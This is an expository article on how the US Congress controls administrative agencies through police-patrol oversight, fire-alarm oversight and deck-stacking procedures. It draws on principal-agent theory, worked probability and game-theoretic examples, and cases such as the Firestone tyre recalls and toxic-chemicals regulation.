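# Police-patrol oversight, fire-alarm oversight and procedural control of agencies

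## Delegated power and the ways a legislature can control it

In most modern states the legislature writes fairly general laws and leaves the rest to administrative agencies, whose appointed officials write detailed rules, inspect, license and fine. Voters do not choose these officials, who usually know far more about their subject than the legislators do. Political scientists have long asked whether an elected legislature can still keep them to the job it gave them, and much of the research concerns the United States Congress. Political scientists distinguish three methods of control. A legislature can inspect the agency itself (police-patrol oversight), act on complaints from the people the agency affects (fire-alarm oversight), or write the agency's procedures so that chosen interests start with an advantage (deck-stacking).

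### Principal and agent

The usual terms for delegation come from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, which has interests or information of its own. Patients delegate to doctors in this way, and Congress delegates to agencies.

In the summer of 2000 Americans learned that failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths over several years. Congress thought the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for vehicle safety, should have dealt with the defect, and passed a law giving it until mid-2002 to set up a system for collecting accident claims from manufacturers. The 2000 election then brought in officials friendlier to the industry. According to *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018), the agency stalled until a House subcommittee held a hearing in 2002, where several members sharply criticised the agency's head. The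 agency completed the first phase of the system nine months later and issued the first resulting recall in 2004.

Hidden information is knowledge about the task that the agent has and the principal lacks. For example, few members of Congress can distinguish a pattern of tread failures from chance as an engineer at the agency can. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe. The subcommittee could see that the work was late, but not whether the staff were struggling with a difficult task or neglecting it. Difficulty was a plausible explanation, since the finished system became the largest non-military computer database in the government.

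If the delay was reluctance, it was agency drift, meaning that the agency's decisions had moved away from what the coalition that passed its statute agreed to. Coalition drift occurs when the legislature itself comes to want something different as its members and majorities change. If a later Congress had decided that tyre reporting was a waste of money, an agency that let the system lapse would have pleased the new majority but broken the bargain of 2000. A coalition therefore has to guard against its own successors as well as against officials. These two precautions conflict, because tight legislative control over the agency also gives the next majority a way to redirect it.

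Mandate creep is agency drift in which an agency extends its power to matters its statute does not cover. Congress accused the tyre agency of doing too little, but it would have been mandate creep if the agency had started using its accident data to tell manufacturers what they could charge.

### Why Congress delegates

Congress could have written the reporting rules itself, but it usually leaves such rules to agencies. The standard explanation is that specialists do specialised work better and legislators cannot master every subject they legislate on. Another explanation is the difficulty of reaching agreement. *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation* (Postell, 2019) reviews the work of David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, who argued that Congress delegates when making policy through its own committees would burden its members more than leaving the matter to an agency. They tested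 this on more than 250 major bills from 1947 to 1992. On their account, Congress delegates more when a subject requires a lot of information and when its parties are less cohesive, and less when the president belongs to the other party.

A less flattering explanation, which Postell calls the abdication hypothesis, is that members of Congress care more about re-election than policy, so they vote for a popular goal, take the credit, and let unelected officials answer for the costs. Postell thinks this explanation is incomplete, because members who did not care what agencies decided would be unlikely to spend so much effort trying to influence them.

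Delegation has drawbacks for the principal, whatever the motive. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins divides them into agency losses and agency costs. Agency losses are choices by the agent that the principal would not have made. Agency costs cover the agent's pay and the expense of supervision. He argues that losses occur when the agent can act without asking first, their interests conflict, and the principal has no effective check on what the agent does.

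Agencies are hard to check effectively in American government. To overturn an agency's decision by statute, Congress needs majorities in the House and Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. An agency that keeps one chamber or the president content is fairly safe. For years Congress avoided this problem with the legislative veto, a clause that let one or both chambers cancel an agency's rule without the president, but the Supreme Court held it unconstitutional in 1983. Much now depends on whether Congress can threaten a credible sanction, meaning a penalty or reversal that the agency believes Congress is able and willing to impose.

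### The institutions involved

An American agency gets its powers from an enabling statute, the law that creates it or gives it a new task. To make a binding rule, it must normally go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 established across the federal government. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone interested may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it adopts a final version.

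Next comes judicial review, in which a person or company harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to set it aside on the grounds that the agency exceeded its statute or skipped a required step. The court can also reject a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency failed to connect its evidence to its decision. Courts can strike down a rule but generally cannot write a replacement, and they act only when somebody sues.

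Congress does most of its own oversight through committees, each responsible for a set of subjects and the related agencies. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 gave these committees a duty of "continuous watchfulness" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight*, 2010). *The Decision of 1946*, a law review article, argues that by passing this act and the Administrative Procedure Act in the same summer, Congress accepted the administrative state and undertook to restrain it through oversight. The article concludes that the restraint failed in the years that followed. Part of the difficulty is that a committee can call officials to a hearing and embarrass them, but, as Feinstein points out, only the full Congress can pass legislation to punish an agency that carries on as before.

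Two sets of auditors supply the committees with information. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and examines how agencies spend money and run their programmes. Inspectors general work inside the agencies, conducting audits and investigations, and report to both the agency head and Congress.

### Three methods of control

In police-patrol oversight, the principal examines a sample of the agent's actions on its own initiative, even if nobody has complained. Committee staff might request the files on fifty tyre investigations that the agency closed last year, or the Government Accountability Office might select them at random. The principal pays for the search even if it finds nothing, and it learns only about the files it opens.

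In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature sets up rules that let affected third parties detect and report violations, and it responds to their reports instead of searching for violations itself. For the tyre agency, that could mean giving injured drivers and tyre makers a right to see the agency's documents, petition it, and take it to court. Much of the work and expense of monitoring then falls on people with a stake in the outcome. Congress may never learn of a violation that none of them notices or can afford to pursue.

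Deck-stacking means writing an agency's procedures to give chosen interests an advantage in its decisions. Suppose one statute lets an agency order a recall unless the manufacturer proves the tyre sound, and another requires the agency to prove the defect first. The two statutes would produce very different numbers of recalls, though neither mentions a particular tyre. In a real example from McCubbins, a company must prove a new drug safe and effective before selling it, whereas under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove a new chemical hazardous before regulating it.

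These methods differ in timing. A legislature exercises ex ante control before an agency acts, through the agency's statute, structure and procedures, and ex post control afterwards, through detection, correction and punishment. Deck-stacking is ex ante, while police patrols are mostly ex post. Fire alarms are both, since the legislature must grant the right to complain in advance and people use it after something has gone wrong. The distinction is also blurred because officials who expect punishment will try to avoid it, so an ex post sanction has much of its effect before the agency decides anything.

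### The charge that Congress had abdicated

People have long complained that Congress does not control the executive. In *Congressional Government* (1885), Woodrow Wilson called "vigilant oversight of administration" as important as legislation and thought Congress was badly equipped for it. He envied the British House of Commons, where members could question ministers about anything and get an answer in public. Congress had only its powers of investigation, which he considered clearly insufficient. He placed little blame on the members, because the Constitution had denied them the means to check the executive promptly.

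Twentieth-century critics reached a similar conclusion through different arguments. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi argued that Congress had given its power over each subject to the interests that cared most about it. In his account, specialised administrators, a few members of Congress and organised groups then bargained over policy, with little influence from voters. The economist William Niskanen focused on hidden information, arguing in 1971 that a bureau that alone knows what its services cost can extract a bigger budget than the legislature would grant if it knew too.

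Ogul (1976), in *Congress Oversees the Bureaucracy*, examined committees in case studies based on nearly one hundred interviews with members of Congress, committee staff, lobbyists and executive officials. According to MacDonald (2023), Ogul's work and an earlier study by John Bibby found that committees gave oversight so little time and effort that nobody could expect them to evaluate agencies or influence their decisions. Ogul was less sceptical than this suggests, though, because he also described "latent" oversight, influence that Congress had where critics saw only inactivity. A later article, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, presents the distinction between patrols and alarms as a reformulation of his idea.

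The reply to the sceptics began with the evidence they relied on. They pointed to how rarely Congress held oversight hearings, how casually it treated agency budgets and appointments, and how little its members seemed to know about what agencies did. In 1982 Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, observed that an agency under firm control would look exactly the same. Hearings are expensive, and Congress can save them for agencies that get out of hand. If officials believe in the threat they will behave, and Congress will seldom have to carry it out. So a lack of hearings fits a Congress that has lost control and also fits one that has nearly perfect control. (It is no evidence for the optimists either.)

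Weingast and Moran therefore looked for something that would differ between the two cases. They studied the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and found that from 1964 to 1976 the mix of cases it brought changed with the political leanings of the Senate subcommittee that supervised it. Other writers explained how such influence could work. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators could rely on complaints instead of inspections. Beginning in 1987, McCubbins, Roger Noll and Weingast argued that procedures could steer an agency in advance.

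None of this refutes Lowi. If an agency follows a subcommittee that does not resemble Congress as a whole, it is not clear that the legislature controls the agency. Weingast and Moran themselves concluded that the real problem was a committee system that let a few members protect agencies for the benefit of their own constituents. McCubbins likewise concedes that evidence of committee influence is not reassuring if committees willingly take part in an agency's capture by interest groups.

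Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, traced much of the disagreement to each side's assumptions. Writers who equated delegation with abdication assumed that bureaucrats would systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators. Their opponents saw a lot of oversight and assumed it was enough. In McCubbins's later summary of the position he and Lupia had reached, delegation can succeed if the principal can tell good agency actions from bad ones, or if the agent has some incentive to take the principal's welfare into account. Whether either condition holds has to be investigated for each agency.

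Sceptics who doubted that committees monitor agencies now look wrong. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe committees' supposed unwillingness to do so as a lingering misperception. In the Congresses Feinstein studied, House committees and subcommittees held a median of 221 critical hearings about agencies each year, and their Senate counterparts 82. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, also finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. These counts probably miss a good deal of oversight. The Congressional Research Service notes that oversight also takes place in casework, confirmation proceedings and informal meetings with officials, which may not be labelled as oversight, and that the amount found depends on the definition used.

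But an agency can sit through many hearings without changing anything it does. We should therefore ask of every kind of evidence, from hearing records to randomised trials to the history of a single agency, whether it shows that the method of control changed what the agency did. Answering that question takes a comparison. The tyre agency finished the first phase of its database nine months after the subcommittee's hearing, but perhaps it would have finished then anyway. Feinstein believes the hearing mattered but grants that the episode alone cannot show it without a comparison to a similar failing on which Congress held no hearing.

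## The case for relying on complaints, and when a complaint can be believed

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz accepted that members of Congress seldom inspected agencies, but argued that this did not prove neglect. Legislators who wanted re-election would sensibly leave most inspection undone and listen for complaints instead. On this view, a shortage of patrols reflects a preference for a different kind of oversight.

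Police-patrol oversight includes reading an agency's documents, commissioning studies, visiting field offices and calling officials to hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators mostly set up formal rules and informal practices that let people with complaints seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress, and they intervene occasionally. Cities similarly put alarm boxes on street corners instead of sending fire engines around to look for smoke.

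McCubbins and Schwartz base their argument on three assumptions. The first, about technology, is that Congress can use both kinds of oversight and mix them. The second, about motives, is that a member wants as much credit as possible for benefits to potential supporters, meaning the voters and groups in the constituency who can help with re-election. The third, about institutions, is that agencies act as agents of Congress, and especially of the subcommittees that control their legal authority and money.

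Suppose an agency awards disability pensions, and a member's staff have a hundred hours to spend on overseeing it. If they read files at random, they will spend nearly all of that time on decisions nobody objects to, which will earn the member no credit with voters. They will also miss most of the constituents the agency has wronged, because they can read only a few files. If they wait for letters of complaint, they will spend every hour on people with a grievance, who will probably remember who dealt with it. Those people have already found the problems with their own time and money, and agencies and courts bear much of the remaining cost. McCubbins and Schwartz concede that alarms may cost as much as patrols in total, but others pay most of that cost, and the member is too remote from it to attract much blame.

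This is a good argument about what legislators will prefer. McCubbins and Schwartz also claimed that alarms secure compliance better than patrols do. Legislators often state their goals so vaguely that an inspector reading the agency's file cannot tell whether the agency has violated them. A complaint identifies a specific person and harm, and gives Congress an occasion to say what it meant.

The two claims need different support. A member who cares about supporters can be content with alarms while the agency drifts badly, as long as the drift hurts people who do not vote in the district or do not know they have been hurt. If a statute is so vague that nobody can identify a violation until a supporter objects, then a violation is partly whatever the supporters of today's members dislike, which may differ from what the enacting coalition agreed. Alarms could then correct agency drift or assist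 coalition drift, depending on who complains and who is in office. The premise about institutions also assumes much of what the claim about results has to prove, which is that agencies do what their subcommittees want.

For fire alarms to control an agency, someone outside it must notice a violation and have the resources to report it. Legislators must then distinguish that report from the others they receive and act on it. Officials must also expect them to act, which can't be taken for granted because Congress finds it hard to reverse an agency by statute. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that procedures can reduce the need for legislators to intervene but cannot remove it, and that procedures sometimes work only because a legislator intervenes. They add that political scientists know far less about legislators' individual decisions to intervene than about the procedures.

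### What a patrol can find

Suppose a fraction r of an agency's decisions are violations and inspectors check n decisions at random. Each is clean with probability 1 − r. All n are clean with probability (1 − r)^n, so the inspectors find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n.

| Share of decisions that are violations | Chance that 200 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
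|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 2% | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the 87% falls to 63%.

The size of the agency hardly affects these chances, provided the sample is a small part of its work, but a sample of the same size misses more victims in a larger agency. If an agency takes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, it commits 1,000 violations. On average, 200 random checks will find two of them, leaving the other 998 victims without help. The checks also do little to deter officials, since any given file has only a one in 500 chance of being inspected. To deter an official whose only worry is the inspection, the penalty would have to be about 500 times what the violation is worth to that person.

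So McCubbins and Schwartz were right that random patrols are a poor way to help particular constituents. But patrols let an overseer estimate how common violations are. If 200 random checks turn up nothing, the overseer can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1.5% of decisions. An overseer can infer almost nothing about that percentage from 200 complaints, because nobody knows how many wronged people kept quiet. A legislator needs this estimate to know whether the agency is drifting, though it is of little use for winning credit. Patrols can also find violations that no outsider is in a position to notice. Inspectors who know where trouble is likely can look there first and find far more than the table suggests, but they then can't estimate the overall rate.

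### When an alarm deserves belief

Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the groups that sound fire alarms are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, so their reports are not necessarily credible.

Bayes' rule shows how false complaints affect the probability that a given complaint is true. Suppose that 100 of an agency's 1,000 decisions are violations and that the victims report every one. If people also complain about 30% of the 900 proper decisions, the legislature receives 100 true complaints and 270 false ones, so the probability that a given complaint is true is 100/370, or 27%. The complaint is informative, since the probability of a violation was only 10% before it arrived, but a legislature that acted against the agency on every complaint would be wrong nearly three times out of four. If people complain about only 5% of the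 proper decisions, there are still 100 true complaints but only 45 false ones, and the probability rises to 100/145, or 69%.

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines what would reduce false complaints, using a game between a legislature and an informant. An agency has proposed a policy to replace the existing one. Both policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the legislature wants whichever is closer to its own preferred point. It knows where the existing policy lies but not where the proposal would land. The informant does know, and claims that the proposal is either better or worse for the legislature than the existing policy. With some probability, an outside verifier then reveals the truth, and an informant who has lied incurs a penalty. The legislature can also pay for its own inspection, which in the model always uncovers the truth. Finally,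 it accepts or rejects the proposal.

Suppose the existing policy is at 0.6 and the legislature would most like 0.4. It gains from any proposal between 0.2 and 0.6 and loses from any other. Let the penalty for lying be 0.4, in the same units as distance along the line, and the chance of verification 25%. The expected penalty for a lie is then 0.1. An informant who also judges policies by their distance from a preferred point can never gain more from a lie than the distance between the proposal and the existing policy, so they have nothing to gain by lying about a proposal within 0.1 of the existing policy. If the informant reports that the proposal is better, the legislature can therefore rule out everything from 0.6 to 0.7. It cannot rule out 0.9, because the informant could gain as much as 0.3 by lying about a proposal there.

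The penalty eliminates small lies but leaves the large ones, where the informant has most at stake. According to Lupia and McCubbins, the legislature learns that certain possibilities cannot be true, not that the informant is honest. A bigger penalty or a better chance of verification rules out more possibilities. The expected penalty is the chance that somebody exposes the lie, times the chance that punishment follows, times the size of the punishment. All three must be above zero for the penalty to deter lying, and Lupia and McCubbins think the chance of exposure is the hardest to secure.

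They derive four conditions that help a legislature learn from an alarm:

- a penalty for lying
- some chance that another source will check the message
- similarity between what the informant wants and what the legislature wants
- costly action that the legislature can observe

Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from alarms. If inspection is also too expensive, delegation amounts to abdication.

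Verification sometimes gives the legislature the truth directly, and the prospect of it discourages people from lying. Lupia and McCubbins mention the Government Accountability Office as one such verifier, so an auditor can make other people's complaints more believable as well as find violations itself. The choice between patrols and alarms is therefore less stark than the 1984 article suggested, because a legislature that abolished its auditors to rely on complaints would make those complaints less believable.

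Legislatures can also verify claims by setting opponents against each other. A lobbyist has reason to be careful if rivals would expose a falsehood, or if he will need access to the member again next year. Competition works best on subjects that matter to many well-informed interests. Where only one side has organised, there may be nobody to contradict it. Bawn notes that organised groups usually have the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to lose, while unorganised people must spend money to find out what the agency is doing and have no reputation at stake. The groups best placed to raise credible alarms therefore tend to be those that already have influence.

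Bawn also doubts that the condition about similar interests often holds in regulation. Legislators represent mixed constituencies and compromise with one another, and agencies have to placate several sides, so both usually take positions between those of the groups that gain from regulation and the groups that pay for it. Congress will rarely find an organised group that wants exactly what it wants, but it tends to know what the groups want. Bawn's example is clean air, where Congress is surer of the positions of the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and the National Coal Association than of what the present rules are achieving.

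Congress can learn from a biased group if it knows the direction of the bias. If the coal industry complains that a rule is too strict, Congress learns little, because the industry would complain about almost any rule. Congress learns much more if the industry says that a rule is reasonable, or if the Sierra Club says that one goes too far.

In the formal model, the condition about costly action refers to a cost that falls on the agency, although people often summarise it as the idea that an alarm is believable when sounding it is expensive. If making a proposal costs the agency the equivalent of 0.15, it will not propose a change smaller than that, so the legislature can infer that any proposal lies below 0.45 or above 0.75. The legislature learns that the change is large, but not whether it is good. Lupia and McCubbins take this logic from the economist Michael Spence, who used it to explain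 how employers distinguish skilled applicants from unskilled ones.

Spence's reasoning can apply to complainants too, but only if filing a true complaint has a better expected return than filing a false one. Suppose that filing costs $500 in fees and time, and that true complaints succeed 80% of the time and false ones 10%. A truthful person will file if more than $625 is at stake, and a liar only if more than $5,000 is. The cost therefore deters many false complaints. But it also deters a pensioner whom the agency has cheated out of $400, and it does not deter a company that hopes to gain a million dollars from a false complaint. If investigators could not tell true complaints from false ones, both would succeed equally often, and the cost would deter people with little at stake whether or not they were telling the truth.

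In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose the $500 cost reduces false complaints to 45 but also deters 40 of the 100 victims from complaining. A complaint is now true with probability 60/105, or 57%, instead of the 69% when every victim complained. About one in 22 of the decisions that draw no complaint is now a violation, whereas none was when every victim complained. An overseer who looks only at the share of complaints that are true will see an improvement on the original 27% and miss the 40 victims who did not complain.

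Legislatures can make it harder or easier to complain. Lupia and McCubbins point out that federal courts generally require people to show damage to their own interests before they can sue an agency, but that some environmental statutes let citizens sue over general environmental quality or harm to endangered species. Some agencies have set up offices that help consumers pay to challenge the agency's proposals. Making it easier to complain brings in more true complaints, and probably more false ones, so it works best alongside some way of checking them.

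An informant who never lies can still raise too many alarms. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe research on American appeal courts, where a judge who dissents from colleagues may be alerting the Supreme Court to a departure from its doctrine. Cross and Tiller proposed in 1998 that the threat of such dissents would discourage departures. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec later modelled the idea and found that a judge with extreme views may dissent over minor departures that the Supreme Court would rather let pass because correcting them takes effort.

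Suppose that departures range evenly in seriousness from 0 to 10, that taking up a case takes effort equal to 6 on the same scale, and that the Court cannot judge how serious a departure is beforehand. If the judge dissents from every departure, their average seriousness is 5, so the Court does best to ignore all the dissents. It then misses the 40% of departures that were worth correcting, although every dissent was accurate.

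### How officials behave when complaints decide their fate

McCubbins and Schwartz count officials' fear of complaints as a benefit, because it discourages violations. Several economists have since modelled the same fear as a source of bad decisions. It discourages officials from making decisions that provoke complaints, which are not always the ones that break the statute.

Cameron and Gordon summarise a model by Canice Prendergast (2003) of agencies that provide services. A client whom the agency wrongly refuses will complain, but one whom it wrongly favours will not. Students likewise contest a grade that is unexpectedly low but not one that is unexpectedly high. Suppose a pensions officer thinks there is a 30% chance that a claimant qualifies. The officer ought to refuse. But refusing carries a 30% chance of a justified complaint, while granting the claim carries a 70% chance of an error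 that nobody will report. If superiors look only at complaints, granting is safer, so the officer will grant claims however weak they are.

If an office granted claims too freely, the overseer would see very few complaints and might conclude that the office was doing well. Taxpayers would lose money, but each would lose so little, and know so little about the case, that they wouldn't complain. Checking a sample of granted claims would expose the problem, so even an agency with many people ready to complain needs some inspection of the decisions that please them.

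In an enforcement agency, the same asymmetry would tend to produce leniency. Companies will certainly object to undeserved fines, but they will not complain about escaping deserved ones. People harmed by a company that escaped a fine might complain, but often they will not know that the agency had a case against it. A rise in complaints about such an agency could therefore mean that officials have begun to exceed their powers, or only that they have begun to enforce the law.

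Hugo Hopenhayn and Susanne Lohmann studied a related problem in the 1990s, in which the overseer receives only crude signals about complicated decisions. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that when politicians rely on easily obtained alarms from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents, and can respond only in simple ways, regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent. For example, if a regulator approves a drug that injures people, newspapers report the injuries. If it keeps a good drug off the market, patients die whom the drug would have saved, and their families usually never learn that it would have helped. A regulator whose minister hears only about the injuries will approve too few drugs. It may also treat two equally risky products differently because the failure of one would make a better news story.

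Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) models officials who want to serve the public but also want to avoid criticism. An interest group will complain publicly when officials make a mistake at its expense, but it has no reason to draw attention to a mistake in its favour. So officials sometimes favour the group even when they believe the public interest lies elsewhere, and they may do so without taking a bribe or sympathising with the industry.

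The theory predicts that state commissions regulating electricity prices in the United States will open more price reviews when their members serve longer terms. A commission that opens a review, and may cut prices, can expect the utility to protest. Commissioners who need reappointment soon should be more anxious to avoid this than those with years left to serve. The 1984 argument, in which fear of an unhappy constituent keeps officials in line, would not predict this pattern. States choose the length of these terms themselves, and those with long terms may differ in other ways that affect prices, so comparing states would provide weaker evidence than an experiment.

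In these models, officials have an incentive to make the errors that go unreported, so an overseer must ask which errors those are. The models do not show that alarms make agencies worse overall, since an agency that nobody can complain about may be worse than one that tries too hard to avoid complaints.

### Several overseers, and judging by results

The discussion so far has treated the legislature as a single listener. In Congress, however, both chambers supervise the same agencies, and within each chamber some committees authorise programmes while others fund them. Conflict among these overseers weakens their control. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, asked whether control would also suffer if they all wanted the same thing.

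In his model, two principals want an agency to carry out a project. They can see what it cost, but not how much of the cost was unavoidable and how much came from lack of effort. Each can pay for an audit, which with some probability reveals how efficient the agency can be. The result leaks to the other principal, because committees follow one another's inquiries and much oversight is on the public record. Each principal then decides how to reward or punish the agency, for example with favours or abuse at a hearing.

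Suppose the truth is worth 10 to each of two committees, and an audit costs 8 and uncovers it 60% of the time. The audit's expected benefit is 6 to each committee, or 12 in total, which exceeds its cost. But the committee that ordered it would pay the full 8 to gain 6, so neither orders one, even though each would benefit if the other did.

Better methods of oversight can make this worse. Suppose an audit now costs 2.3 and succeeds half the time. One audit has a 50% chance of uncovering the truth and two have a 75% chance. The second audit is worth 2.5 to the committee that orders it, which is more than it costs, so both committees order one. If the success rate rises to 70%, a second audit adds only 21 percentage points, worth 2.1, so only one committee orders an audit. The chance of uncovering the truth therefore falls from 75% to 70%. Gailmard shows that a more effective technique can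 even reduce the principals' combined welfare.

Gailmard's argument covers alarms as well as patrols, whenever legislators have to spend time or favours to get information or act on it. Following up a complaint takes staff time, while every committee that deals with the agency benefits if it behaves better. But publicity goes to whoever runs the inquiry, and Gailmard includes such private rewards in his model. These rewards can offset legislators' reluctance to spend time or favours on oversight, though they would probably direct attention to whatever makes news.

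Clinton et al. (2014) examined congressional influence under a president of the opposing party and found that Congress has less influence over an agency's policy, relative to the president, when more committees oversee the agency. Gailmard's model predicts this, but we would also expect it if the committees wanted different things and sent the agency conflicting instructions, which Gailmard deliberately left out of his model. The finding therefore supports his conclusion that many overseers can mean less control, but it does not show that his mechanism is the reason.

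An overseer can also judge an official by results, without using inspections or complaints. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) compares this approach with inspection and calls it a "fire alarm", although no third party complains in its model, where everyone can see whether a project succeeded. An administration supervises a civil servant whose effort it cannot observe and whose ability neither of them knows. It can pay for monitoring, which may produce proof that the civil servant shirked and never produces false proof. The administration needs such proof to dismiss the civil servant under "just-cause" employment, but not under "at-will" employment.

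An administration that can dismiss civil servants at will never monitors them, because it can fire them for a failed project alone. When the administration and the civil servant belong to the same party, the civil servant works harder if judged by results than if monitored under just-cause rules. A monitored civil servant who shirks is at risk only if caught, whereas one judged by results has a reason to prevent every failure.

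This advantage disappears if the administration mainly wants to replace opponents with its own supporters. A civil servant from the other party who expects to be dismissed however well they work has no reason to make an effort. Alexander and Holloway find that the more such civil servants an administration inherits, the better just-cause protection performs relative to dismissal at will. Penalties influence an agent only if the agent believes that behaving well will avoid them, so a principal who punishes too readily loses control much as one who never punishes does.

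Judging an agency by results also works only when failures are visible. A pension paid to someone who does not qualify looks the same from outside as one paid to someone who does, and a useful drug that never reached the market leaves nothing to examine. An overseer who waits for results will therefore miss many of the same errors as one who waits for complaints.

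## How procedures are written to steer an agency in advance

A legislature can learn from inspections, complaints and visible failures that an agency has departed from its instructions. In 1989 McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that even if Congress detected every departure immediately and at no cost, it would often be unable to restore the earlier policy. They concluded that Congress controls an agency most effectively before it acts, through the procedures it has to follow.

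### The reversal problem

In a simple model, policies are points on a line, with higher numbers meaning stricter regulation. A new law needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the President (leaving aside veto overrides). The House prefers a policy of 2, the Senate 5 and the President 8. The existing policy is at 12, which all three consider too strict. Congress passes a law that moves it to 5, and the President signs because 5 is three steps from 8, while 12 is four steps away.

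Suppose the agency then enforces 7 instead of 5. The House and Senate want to return to 5, but the President prefers 8 and vetoes the correction because it would move policy from one step away to three. The agency is also safe from correction anywhere else between 2 and 8, because a move up would hurt the House and a move down would hurt the President.

If the agency goes to 10, all three want a correction. But the President wants 8, and 10 is only two steps from that, so the President will not sign anything below 6. All three prefer 8 to anything higher, so the new law will fall between 6 and 8, depending on who bargains best. They cannot get back to 5, although none of them has changed their mind since agreeing on it. The President accepted 5 only because the alternative was 12, and the agency has now changed the alternative to 10.

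An agency that understands this can exploit it. It can choose 7 if it wants 7, but if it wants 10 it should stop at 8, because going higher would invite a correction, possibly to below 8.

An agency can split the coalition that passed its statute even within a single chamber, where a majority is enough and no member has a veto. McCubbins and his co-authors give the example of a committee that controls which bills reach a vote and needs the support of one of two other members. The committee makes a deal with one of them, but after the agency shifts the policy, the committee's best available deal is with the other. The committee and its original partner both end up worse off than under the first agreement.

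McCubbins and colleagues limit the result to a game played once, in which the agency chooses a policy and the politicians respond. They acknowledge that repeated dealings allow more complicated behaviour. Congress and its agencies do deal with each other repeatedly, which probably makes agencies less safe than the example suggests. The President might help to reverse a move to 7 if the agency's next departure could be to 3. Annual budgets also have a different default from permanent laws. Without an agreed budget the agency has no money, so the House can refuse to fund enforcement at 7 even though it could not repeal the policy. Congress does this with riders, clauses in budget bills that forbid an agency to spend money on a particular case or rule. One bill can contain riders against many departures, so a member who likes one of them may still vote to stop them all.

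The threat of new legislation does little to restrain an agency that keeps one veto holder content. All three veto holders also have reasons to constrain the agency in advance. None of them knows yet which way it will drift, and each could lose. If the agency remained free to choose, each would spend effort pressing it to side with them, and much of that effort would cancel out. The agency could also demand favours in return for its support.

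The simplest remedy is to write the policy into the statute, but legislators cannot do this when the right policy depends on technical facts that nobody has discovered yet. They usually still know which interests they want to favour, and can give those interests an advantage in the agency's decisions.

### The tools of deck-stacking

An agency's procedures affect what information it must use, and therefore how much it depends on the people who supply that information. They can also stop the agency from presenting politicians with a policy that is already settled. Ordinary statutory provisions set these procedures, and many of them look technical or neutral.

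Disclosure rules make an agency announce its plans before it acts. The Administrative Procedure Act imposes a general notice requirement. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 goes further and requires federal agencies to publish a statement of the environmental effects of major projects. An agency that plans a dam must describe the damage to the valley, so it pays to produce much of the material that the dam's opponents can use in a campaign or lawsuit.

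In the earlier example, a disclosure requirement would force the agency to announce its move to 7 while the policy was still at 5. Notice alone would not persuade the President to sign a law forbidding the move. McCubbins and colleagues suggest that politicians can agree to block any departure while they are unsure what form it will take. Early notice also gives them time to rally their constituents before the new policy has beneficiaries who will defend it. But if the President already knows that the agency is heading for 7, early notice helps the House mainly by letting its supporters submit comments, prepare a lawsuit or press for a rider.

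The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests show that 40 of 100 new products are safe and 10 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 50. If manufacturers must prove safety, as with drugs, 40 products reach the market. If the agency must prove danger, as it had to for chemicals under the 1976 act, 90 do. Legislators can choose between these results without knowing anything about the products. In 2016, Congress moved new chemicals closer to the rule for drugs by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to decide on a chemical's risks before a company could start making it.

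Evidence standards determine how well an agency must support a rule if someone challenges it in court. Courts usually consider whether the rule is arbitrary and capricious. The Toxic Substances Control Act instead required "substantial evidence" for rules restricting chemicals already on the market, a standard that courts treated as more demanding. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a ban on most products containing asbestos in 1989, after ten years of preparation. An appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because it found the evidence inadequate.

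A demanding standard helps whoever holds the data, usually the regulated industry. McCubbins and colleagues add that it tends to help established companies more than their future competitors, because nobody represents factories that do not yet exist. An agency with its own researchers and a lenient standard of review depends less on organised interests.

Standing is the right to bring a case. Under the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937, the Secretary of Agriculture can set minimum prices that dairies must pay farmers for milk. Dairies can challenge these orders, but the Supreme Court held in 1984 that consumers cannot, even though higher farm prices can make their milk more expensive. Officials considering a higher minimum therefore have to prepare for a lawsuit from dairies but not from consumers.

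Congress can also let agencies pay people to take part in their proceedings. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 let the Federal Trade Commission cover the costs of participants who represented an interest that would otherwise go unheard and who could not afford to appear. In *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*, Tobias counts fourteen federal agencies that experimented with such payments. A principal purpose of the payments was to correct the imbalance between regulated companies and non-commercial groups.

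Congress can also give a second body a veto. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the Army Corps of Engineers issues permits to fill in wetlands, and the Environmental Protection Agency can veto the use of a site. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act created a less obvious veto by having the Justice Department represent the Environmental Protection Agency in court. The department could undermine a rule it disliked by defending it badly.

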